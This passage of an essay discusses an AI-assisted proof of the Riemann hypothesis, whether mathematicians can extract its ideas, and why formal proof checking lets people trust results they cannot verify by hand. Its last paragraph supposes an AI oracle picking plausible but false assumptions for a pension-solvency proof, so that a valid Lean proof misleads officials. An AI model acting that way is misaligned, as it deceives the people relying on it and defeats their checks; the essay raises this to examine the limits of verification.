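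Others expect people to extract the ideas eventually. Alpöge predicts massive simplification, while the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects the work to take years. Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT imagine AI agents turning a vast library of machine-found mathematics into a form people can follow, with mathematicians as its interpreters. (Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July.) The shortened version appeared only five days after the original, which supports the optimists. Within ten days, the company Axiom had extended the method to whole families of number fields, assuming three published theorems. Mathematicians can build on the argument before they have a full readable account of it, but neither achievement shows that they will find a simple reason behind it.

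### Questions without a checker

A theorem can be useful even if nobody can explain it. Gary Miller and Eric Bach showed decades ago that, if the generalised Riemann hypothesis is true, a simple procedure can determine whether a number n is prime in at most about 2(ln n)² trials, or roughly 106,000 for a 100-digit number. Programmers can now rely on this guarantee without understanding the mathematics behind it.

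People could trust the result without understanding it because mathematics already had a way to check proofs. They had agreed on the axioms, the formal statements were short enough for a person to read and compare with the ordinary ones, and a program could check whether each step was valid. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reaction that the methods should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Most questions people would want to ask an oracle can't be definitely tested.

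A formal proof can help with questions outside mathematics only once people have turned them into mathematics. Suppose a government asks whether a pension reform is sound, and an oracle proves in Lean that the fund will stay solvent for forty years if wages rise by 1.5% a year and people retire at 67. Lean's proof checker can confirm that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, but not that wages will rise by 1.5% or that a solvent fund will pay enough to live on. If the oracle also chose the assumptions, it could have picked ones that officials would find plausible even if they were false, and the proof would still be valid.
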